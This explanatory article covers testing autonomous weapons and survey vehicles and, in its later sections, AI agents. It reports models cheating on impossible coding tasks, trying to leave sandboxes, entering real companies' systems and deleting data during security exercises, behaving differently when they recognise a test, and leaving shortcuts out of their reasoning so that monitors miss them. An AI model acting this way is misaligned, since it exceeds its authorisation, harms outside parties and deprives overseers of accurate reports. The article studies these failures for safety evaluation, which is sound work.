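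The scenario that 商傳媒 describes includes no jamming, decoys or loss of contact. The operator can approve an attack only over a working link, so if the link fails after the lead vehicle stops, the vehicle has to choose between waiting, withdrawing and moving somewhere with better reception. A decoy in the satellite image could send the whole team to the wrong hill before any vehicle had observed anything. DARPA planned further tests in December to collect soldiers' feedback.

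In a January 2026 test over a snowy range, a Swedish drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) reports that people set the parameters and started the mission, while a pilot stood by but never intervened. The drone was a BAE Systems model with software from the startup Scaleout. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can also locate and attack radar transmitters by itself, but ranking different kinds of object is a broader choice than homing in on one kind of signal.

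Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that the drone's small onboard model needs neither human input nor outside communications, so jamming its link should not prevent an attack. But the team kept the link open throughout the test, so the test did not show how the software would behave if contact failed partway through. A drone operating without a link also cannot receive an order to stop, and it remains vulnerable to decoys that fool its camera.

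Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone also relied on a human-drawn map, so the test did not show how it would cope with a map that was wrong or out of date. One successful strike is also very little evidence about reliability, because by the zero-failure calculation it rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. A more demanding trial would place a dummy next to the real engineering vehicle, add an ambulance that the drone must never attack, put deliberate mistakes in the map, and repeat the mission many times with the link cut at different moments.

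## What can be known about a mission nobody watched

When a machine loses its communications link, its operators can no longer see what it is doing. Afterwards they may have a record of its path, a decision log if the machine comes back, and whatever bystanders or other sensors observed. From these they can often work out where the machine went and what it hit, but much less often which subgoal it was pursuing.

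### One track, two subgoals

Suppose a boat follows the survey vehicle and tracks it acoustically. The vehicle finishes lane nine, turns onto the line of lane ten, runs along it for 1 kilometre and surfaces. At the end of lane nine its estimated position error was 60 metres, so the requirements did not allow it to start another lane.

If the software had chosen to survey lane ten, it broke that rule and then gave up the lane. If it had chosen to inspect an object that happened to lie 1 kilometre along the same line, it broke no rule, and it surfaced afterwards to correct its position. The boat's crew would see the same movements in both cases. Bayes' theorem shows how much the track can tell them:

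$$\frac{P(\text{survey}\mid\text{track})}{P(\text{inspect}\mid\text{track})}=\frac{P(\text{track}\mid\text{survey})}{P(\text{track}\mid\text{inspect})}\times\frac{P(\text{survey})}{P(\text{inspect})}$$

If both subgoals are equally likely to produce this track, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the track leaves the crew's odds unchanged. More precise tracking would not help, but a different track might. If the vehicle had run the full 5 kilometres at a steady speed, an inspection would be a poor explanation. Movement therefore reveals some choices, but testers can't rely on it to reveal the ones they care about. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that observed performance is not enough to evaluate a system's decisions, and that testers need new instruments to diagnose them.

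### What to put in a decision log

The Department of Defense calls this kind of recording *cognitive instrumentation*. Developers build tools into the software that capture what it perceives, how it reasons and what it plans, both in tests and in operation. With a good log, testers can tell a coding error from a weak algorithm, too little training data or a broken sensor. For the decision at the end of lane nine, it might contain the following:

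| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, inspections allowed | Whether this is the software that testers approved |
| Inputs, with times | Battery, speed and sonar readings | Whether a sensor was wrong |
| Beliefs, with their uncertainty | Position error 60 metres, object 1 kilometre ahead | Whether the software misread its inputs |
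| Subgoals considered | Inspect 0.72, surface 0.71, survey ruled out | Whether it applied the rules, and how close the choice was |
| Choice and trigger | Inspect, after a new sonar contact | Which subgoal explains the track |
| Safety monitor | No takeover | Whether the planner or the backup was in control |

The rejected options are worth keeping. Here the vehicle very nearly surfaced instead, so a slightly different sonar reading might have changed its choice.

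Outside testers can rarely add such a log. According to ROS-RVFT, a set of guidelines for testing robots that use the common software framework ROS, logging depends on hooks in the code, and it is unrealistic to assume that a test team has the source code or knows which events to log. The guidelines ask developers to provide an interface for recording and filtering data. Buyers should ask for this interface early. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on autonomous weapons from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

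Storage is the easier part. If the vehicle writes a 20-kilobyte entry every minute, it will produce 1,800 entries, or 36 megabytes, over 30 hours. Raw sonar data at 1 megabyte a second would add 108 gigabytes, which still fits on a small drive. Self-driving test cars produce far more, about 4 terabytes each per day on average, according to an industry estimate in Brook-Jones (2022), *Applied Intuition releases log management handbook*.

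Sending the data is much harder. Over an underwater acoustic link that carries 1,000 bits a second, the 36 megabytes would take 80 hours to send, and the sonar data would take 27 years. But a 40-byte summary of each new subgoal, with the vehicle's charge, position and estimated error, would take a third of a second. The vehicle can therefore report its choices during the mission, but the evidence needed to check them has to stay on board until the vehicle returns.

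The Department of Defense also warns of data overload. Seventy missions would produce 126,000 entries, and a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 2,100 hours. Software can pick out the entries that break a written rule, and the reviewer can then sample the rest for poor choices that no rule forbids.

Even a complete log can be misleading or hard to interpret. It records the software's estimates, so a faulty battery gauge will produce an entry that looks normal but is wrong. When a neural network makes the choice, the log may contain a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret. A language model's written reasoning may not match the calculation that produced its choice. The department accepts that cognitive instrumentation may not be enough to make AI components understandable, and says that resources for this instrumentation are still lacking.

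### Replaying a decision

A log becomes more useful when engineers can run the decision again. A replay usually goes like this:

1. Load the same software version, settings and stored memory onto a computer ashore.
2. Feed it the recorded sensor readings and messages in their original order and at their original times.
3. Compare each choice with the one in the log.
4. Once they match, change one input and see whether the choice changes.

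The last step is to test the explanation in the log. If the log lists a new sonar contact as the reason for the inspection, engineers can delete the contact and rerun the decision. If the vehicle still turns onto the line of lane ten, something else caused the choice.

Even when the log is accurate, a replay can fail to reproduce a choice because its timing differs from the mission's. For example, a replay of the Remote Agent's deadlock would have run normally if it had delivered the missed signal a few milliseconds earlier. Logging can also shift the timing, because recording takes processor time. If developers test with full logging and then switch it off to save power, the vehicle at sea runs with timing that nobody has tested.

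Randomness is another cause. Many planners sample possible routes at random, so the log has to include the random numbers or the seed that generated them. Parallel processors can also add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences may change which of two nearly equal options the planner chooses.

Inputs can be missing from the log as well. The software may have used a map that someone later replaced, a message from the operator, or settings it had adjusted during an earlier mission. Engineers may not realise that an input mattered until the replay goes wrong.

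Once one choice in a replay differs from the original mission, the rest of the replay is of little use, because the recorded sonar data come from places the vehicle would no longer have visited. Suppose each of 40 decisions has a 2 per cent chance of coming out differently. The chance of reproducing the whole mission is then $0.98^{40}$, or about 45 per cent. If the vehicle saves its full internal state at each decision point, engineers can replay each decision separately, so a mismatch at one does not affect the replay of the next.

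If the random numbers are missing from the log, engineers can replay the decision 100 times with different ones. If the vehicle inspects the object in 64 replays and surfaces in 36, the logged choice to inspect was ordinary for this software. If it never inspects the object, the log or the replay is missing something important.

### When the log does not come back

Suppose an operator sends the survey vehicle on 100 missions and recovers 70 readable logs, 3 of which show a forbidden subgoal. On the other 30 missions, the vehicle sank or its log was unreadable. What share of all 100 missions involved a forbidden subgoal?

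If none of the 30 missing missions did, the share is 3 in 100. If all of them did, it is 33 in 100. So the true share lies between 3 and 33 per cent, and the logs alone cannot narrow it further. In general, if a fraction $r$ of missions return logs and a fraction $q$ of those show a forbidden subgoal, the true share $\theta$ satisfies

$$rq \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; rq + (1-r)$$

The width of the range is $1-r$, the fraction of logs missing, so more missions do not narrow it if that fraction stays the same. With 10,000 missions, 7,000 logs and 300 forbidden subgoals, the range is still 3 to 33 per cent. Missing logs therefore differ from a short record, where every clean mission tightens the zero-failure bound.

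Most people would divide 3 by 70 and report 4.3 per cent. That is right only if the lost missions resemble the recovered ones, and there is good reason to doubt it when the worst conditions destroy vehicles. Suppose the missions divide like this:

| Conditions | Missions | Logs returned | Forbidden subgoals in those logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak current | 60 | 58 | 1 |
| Strong current | 40 | 12 | 2 |

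Two of the 12 logs from strong currents show a forbidden subgoal. If the 28 vehicles lost in strong currents chose forbidden subgoals at the same rate, they would add about 4.7 cases and raise the overall share to 7.7 per cent. This adjustment, which uses only weather records, nearly doubles the estimate.

This figure may still be too low, because a forbidden choice can cause the loss of the vehicle and its log. A vehicle that starts a lane without enough charge is more likely to sink than one that turns for home. If only one in five missions with a forbidden subgoal brings back a log, the 3 such missions on record represent 15.

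An operator could fairly object that 33 per cent is far too pessimistic as an estimate, since fishing nets and leaking seals sink vehicles whatever subgoals they choose. But the range shows how much an approval depends on guesswork about the lost missions. If the authority accepts forbidden subgoals on at most 10 per cent of missions, the system qualifies only if no more than 7 of the 30 lost missions involved one. That is 23 per cent, more than five times the rate in the recovered logs. The operator then has to argue that the rate on the lost missions was no higher than this, and evidence from wreckage or the weather can help test that claim.

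### The Patriot shootdowns

Investigators of real accidents have had to work with similar gaps. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot is less autonomous than a system that chooses its own subgoals, but its software classifies targets, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

On 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements. From this evidence they could establish that the battery's radar display had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and that the battery had asked for an electronic identification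 signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The investigators had to infer why the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had checked the encrypted identification signal before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any request during the mission. The investigators ruled out external damage and a mistake by the navigator. They considered a power failure the "most likely explanation" and asked for more research into how the equipment could fail.

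Later accounts stated this with varying certainty. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) quotes US Central Command officials as saying that an equipment failure led to the misidentification. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) more cautiously calls the fault "presumed".

The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, is harder to reconstruct. According to a Central Command summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how anyone had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

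*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on a later assessment of both shootdowns, gives a different account of the order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, to get a second look before firing. A false missile track then appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

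In both accounts, an order from the command centre came before the launch. They differ on whether a person decided to fire or the software did so after a person removed the last obstacle. The right repair depends on which is true, since better identification would not stop an officer from setting off a launch by accident. The detailed inquiry reports are classified, so outsiders can't check either version against the system's records. Even with access to classified material, the Defense Science Board (2005) often found "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

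The error rate is uncertain too. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, 2 of which were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the same two shootdowns also amount to about 1 in 20,000 flights. Neither figure shows how often the software misclassified a friendly aircraft, because some misclassifications may not have led to a launch. Operational tests before the war had already revealed the problem.

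Sometimes people dispute even which weapon fired. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that early accounts of a more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait disagreed over whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired.

### The drones in Libya

In Libya, investigators had far less evidence. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that, during fighting in 2020, retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

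The panel documented that Kargu-2s had reached Libya, in breach of the arms embargo. Its text does not establish that a machine chose to attack people by itself, although many readers took it as the first known case. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks, and a drone programmed to work without a data link may still have had an operator at the time. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

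The sourcing is also unclear. Aviation Week wrote that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but in the panel's report that footnote follows a sentence about jamming. A broader footnote for the whole passage lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies, the panel's own analysis and social media, without linking any of them to the claim about autonomy.

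Others repeated the claim with more certainty. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) opens by describing a drone that "autonomously attacked soldiers", although Zak Kallenborn, the expert it interviews, says nobody knows whether the weapon was used autonomously against people.

Turkish denials are not conclusive either. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but its website described an autonomous mode. A Turkish official, quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, said that the armed forces have a clear procedure for issuing the final order, but this does not show what happened in a particular attack.

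Witnesses on the ground could not have resolved this because an autonomous drone looks just like any other, as UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* observes. Lane ten had the same problem, but the Kargu-2 also carries an explosive that destroys the drone and any log on board when it attacks. Records from a control station might show whether a link existed, but they would not show how the software picked its target unless the drone had sent that information before it hit.

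### Getting more evidence home

One remedy is a recorder that survives the loss of the vehicle, perhaps in a float that breaks away and sends a radio signal. Suppose such recorders come back from 24 of the survey vehicle's 30 lost missions, and 5 of them show a forbidden subgoal. The possible share of missions with a forbidden subgoal then narrows from 3–33 per cent to 8–14 per cent. The 6 missions whose recorders are still missing may be the worst cases, with the vehicle lost at great depth or taken by an opponent.

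A recorder also stores only the signals engineers connected to it. Investigators had the Tornado's data recorder but still had to infer why the aircraft gave no reply. Machine Design's *Independent Thinking* argues for an onboard "independent witness" in self-driving cars, separate from the driving software. A second record helps when the driving software has crashed or its log is suspect, because investigators can compare the two. But a separate camera cannot record which subgoals the planner rejected.

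In contested waters, an opponent may recover a recorder that floats to the surface and learn the vehicle's decision rules from it. Designers can encrypt the log with a public key and keep the private key ashore, so that the vehicle can write entries but cannot read them back. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which makes later changes easy to detect. Neither measure corrects errors in the sensor data that the vehicle records.

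Delayed transmission gives the operator some record of the mission even if the vehicle is never recovered. The vehicle stores short summaries and sends them when it surfaces or when sending is least likely to reveal its position. But the messages stop some time before the vehicle is lost, so they mostly cover uneventful hours and may omit the decision that caused the loss. Suppose 20 of the 30 lost vehicles had sent summaries, and 4 of those included a forbidden subgoal. The lower end of the range would rise from 3 to 7 per cent, but the upper end would stay at 33 because any of the other 26 lost vehicles could have made an unreported forbidden choice. More frequent messages would shorten the gap before the loss, but each one gives an opponent another chance to find the vehicle.

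Independent sensors can record facts that the vehicle's own log can't. The Defense Science Board confirmed eight of Patriot's nine engagements of enemy missiles in Iraq as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, but it could call the ninth only a probable success. For the survey vehicle, listening devices on the seabed could record its true position and reveal a cross-current it had not detected. They would not show which of the two subgoals the vehicle chose on lane ten, so testers also need the log.

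Most real missions take the vehicle beyond the range of such devices. An error in its position may then go unnoticed until another vessel surveys the same seabed and the two maps don't match.

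## Testing general-purpose AI agents

An AI agent that works entirely on computers is easier to observe than an underwater vehicle, because its operator can save every command it issues and every reply it receives. Its limits are much harder to write down, because people use the same agent to repair software, book travel and look for security flaws, and nobody has listed all the subgoals those jobs might involve.

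### How an instruction becomes a subgoal

A *language model* is a neural network that produces text by continuing whatever text it receives. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. The agent then works in a loop:

1. The model receives the operator's instruction and a description of the tools.
2. It writes some reasoning, followed by a command.
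3. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next command, until it reports that it has finished or runs out of time.

An operator might ask an agent to get a website working again. The agent writes that it should read the error logs, then that it needs a password to read them, and then that it could use a colleague's password. Each subgoal serves the one before it, but the operator would have forbidden using a colleague's password if anyone had thought of it.

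*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a longer chain of subgoals. During a security exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 set out to open an account with an online service. It needed an email address to open the account, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the phone number, so it tried to find money.

An engineer can state much of the survey vehicle's operating envelope in numbers, such as currents of up to 1 kilometre an hour. An agent's conditions of use include any text it might read and any computer it might reach. The most important condition is often whether the agent has permission to act, which no instrument can measure. A command that is routine maintenance on the operator's server can be a crime on a stranger's. For many jobs, operators should restrict an agent to a list of named computers, but an agent restricted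 this way would be of little use for researching a question on the open web.

Rare lapses also matter more in long tasks. If an agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing an unauthorised subgoal at each action, it has an 18 per cent chance of choosing at least one during a task of 2,000 actions. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in that exercise.

### What a test contains

To find out whether an agent will choose an unauthorised subgoal, testers give it a reason to. A simple test might look like this:

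| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Repair a program so that it passes its automatic checks |
| Temptation | One check is faulty, so no honest repair can pass it, but the agent can edit the checks |
| Boundary | The instructions forbid changes to the checks |
| Scoring | Whether the agent edits them, and whether it reports that the task is impossible |

The boundary has to be clear enough that an agent wouldn't cross it through misunderstanding. But a very explicit boundary mostly tests whether the agent follows an order it has just read, so testers should also try versions in which the agent has to infer the boundary. They should count failed attempts to cross it, since a failed attempt reflects the same choice as a successful one. They also need versions of the task that can be solved without crossing the boundary, because otherwise an agent that always gave up would get a perfect score.

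*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information. Training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules before acting cut the rate of this behaviour from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

Results from 2026 show that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the instructions warned against it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of warning cut its rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent. The older Claude Opus 4.6's rate on those screen tasks rose from 24 to 31.6 per cent with the warning. *Testing Scheming Drivers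 on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found a similar reversal in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects depending on the rest of the prompt. A rate measured with one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another.

The type of task matters too. Anthropic tested eight models in two simulated settings. The first was a security exercise with no solution within the permitted systems, and the testers counted severely harmful actions, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the agent could not finish ordinary coding work without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed-off computer it ran on.

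| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. Testers who had run only the sandbox tests would have considered it the safest of the eight. Each figure comes from 150 runs, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the newest models in the security exercise is far too large to be chance, though the gap between 31 and 33 per cent could easily be. None of the figures measures how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke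 bad behaviour and nobody knows how often users set impossible tasks.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a less contrived case, in which an agent from an official tutorial received an unexpected reply from one of its tools. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and a safe refusal that would have obeyed it, but it broke the rule anyway and hid this from the user. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less often on complex tasks.

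### Why training might favour violations

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers an explanation based on incentives. Developers train agents by rewarding completed tasks and penalising violations that a monitor detects. Suppose a completed task earns $R$ and a detected violation costs $P$. The agent succeeds with probability $s_v$ if it breaks a rule and $s_h$ if it doesn't, and the monitor detects a fraction $d$ of violations. Breaking the rule earns more on average when

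$$(s_v-s_h)\,R > d\,P$$

If honest work succeeds 10 per cent of the time, a violation raises that to 70 per cent, and the penalty is twice the reward, the agent gains on average from violations unless the monitor's detection rate, $d$, is at least 30 per cent. On this account, more training can make an agent less safe, partly because it can teach the agent to avoid detection, which lowers $d$.

Anthropic's experiments partly support this, since they suggest that flawed training tasks can cause serious misbehaviour but don't always do so. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. None of the eight Claude models in the table repeated the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38 per cent of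 runs. In ordinary training, however, the share of episodes in which models argued their way around a rule was roughly 2 to 4 per cent and did not rise.

Developers can add training tasks that reward an agent for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Baum replies that an agent able to recognise such tasks may learn to respect rules only in those tasks. Similarly, an agent that can recognise a test may respect rules only while it is being tested.

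### When a model judges whether its surroundings are real

Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

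Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that it does: their models broke rules less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. Suppose a model treats its surroundings as simulated in a fraction $w$ of runs. Its overall rate of harmful choices is then

$$h = w\,h_{\text{sim}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{real}}$$

Suppose a model makes harmful choices in 1 per cent of the runs it classifies as simulated and 10 per cent of those it classifies as real. If it classifies a fifth of test runs as real, testers will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent. If it classifies only 5 per cent of runs in real use as simulated, the rate there will be about 9.6 per cent. A model that misbehaves only in runs it classifies as simulated will look worse in tests than in use, but it becomes dangerous whenever it mistakes the real world for a simulation.

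Claude models made that mistake and related ones in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. All four took place in security exercises that required the model to find a piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the models connected to the internet. None of the instructions listed which systems the models were allowed to access.

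| Model | How it described its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a real firm's database |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Entered an outsider's system, then stopped on recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Copied and deleted a real company's user data |
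| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outsider's system and read one person's data |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three incidents. At the time, Anthropic regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that judgement and described the models' reasoning as biased and their actions as reckless.

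One experiment did much to change the assessment. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, without the surrounding text, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement from it that the evidence was real. The model could evidently recognise the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

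The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. When they added stronger signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, much as before. Only a flat statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

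Reminders of the permitted scope worked, but their effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, and only 40 per cent of the time after three more turns of its own work. A test that states the rule just before the agent has a chance to break it will therefore overestimate how well the agent obeys a rule it read hours earlier.

Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than whether the target was real. When asked during replays, it answered that the target was a real company 89 per cent of the time, but it also claimed to have authorisation 75 per cent of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate of action against it from 69 per cent to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions were reading. A direct note from the operator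 cut the rate to zero.

The research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions offered an independent chance of stopping, the model would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic could not tell which was true, so the fact that the model stopped once is weak evidence that it would stop in the next run.

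Agents also need an acceptable way to give up, just as the survey vehicle can return with an unfinished map. When Anthropic gave the research model a command to end the task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abort its exercise, but its abort command did not work.

Anthropic's usual tests before release had not revealed the problem. Those tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but omitted some runs with internet access, and the fourth incident came to light only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. In both searches, software and AI selected what people read,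 so something subtle could have been missed.

A simulated copy of an incident cannot establish how newer models would behave in a real one. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This does not show that they would avoid such actions in the real world, because they could mistake a real environment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident.

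Connecting an agent to the real internet on purpose avoids this ambiguity but puts outsiders at risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test that also led to unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) puts the institute's total at 19 unauthorised actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest by Mythos 5.

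### When the written reasoning leaves things out

Testers read a model's reasoning as part of its decision log, and much of the evidence about the Claude incidents comes from that reasoning. But a model can learn to leave things out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

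According to Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent during the run. If actual shortcuts rose by as much, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of shortcuts the model did not mention would have grown from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A tester who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

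In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. One would expect a drop, because the penalty made mentioning a shortcut less rewarding than taking one without mentioning it.

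Even reasoning that omits nothing can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its automatic monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about half. The model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which made the actions look permissible. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's incident, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. Testers can run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this produces more false alarms.

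Better behaviour does not guarantee more readable reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model follows restrictions more often than its predecessor but has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Interviewing a model does not solve the problem either. During replays, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27 per cent when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply.

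### What stands in for a certificate

General-purpose agents reach users without the kind of certificate an aircraft needs. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own decision to release a model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives two reasons: the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

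This is the best evidence that such decisions can work. OpenAI had the model, the test results and the power to stop the launch, and it gave up a product due within weeks. But a developer that sets its own release standard also profits when its model meets that standard. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few tasks that taught it to respect obstacles and one without. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the range of normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now regards removing those tasks as a mistake. Competing developers can also judge similar risks differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, while both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

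A release decision also comes too late to prevent harm during testing, as in all four Claude incidents. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it. Some developers also write out their reasoning as an assurance case. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's first attempt took six months and ran to 60 pages.

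Outside evaluators who are given access can check a developer's account against records that it would never publish. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate the four incidents independently. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent. Evaluators still depend on the developer to grant access and agree on its scope. No team can read all 481 million transcripts, so evaluators also have to trust a search tool or build their own.

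Google's case shows the value of a second opinion. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies during testing. According to *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Google considered the episode mistaken identity rather than misalignment, so it had not disclosed it before journalists approached the company. The model had stopped each time. Google may be right, but Anthropic first explained its own incidents in a similar way and changed its mind after weeks of experiments.

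Governments can demand access to a model without the developer's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a regulator has to know which models and tests to examine, and Google's case shows that developers don't always disclose incidents unprompted.

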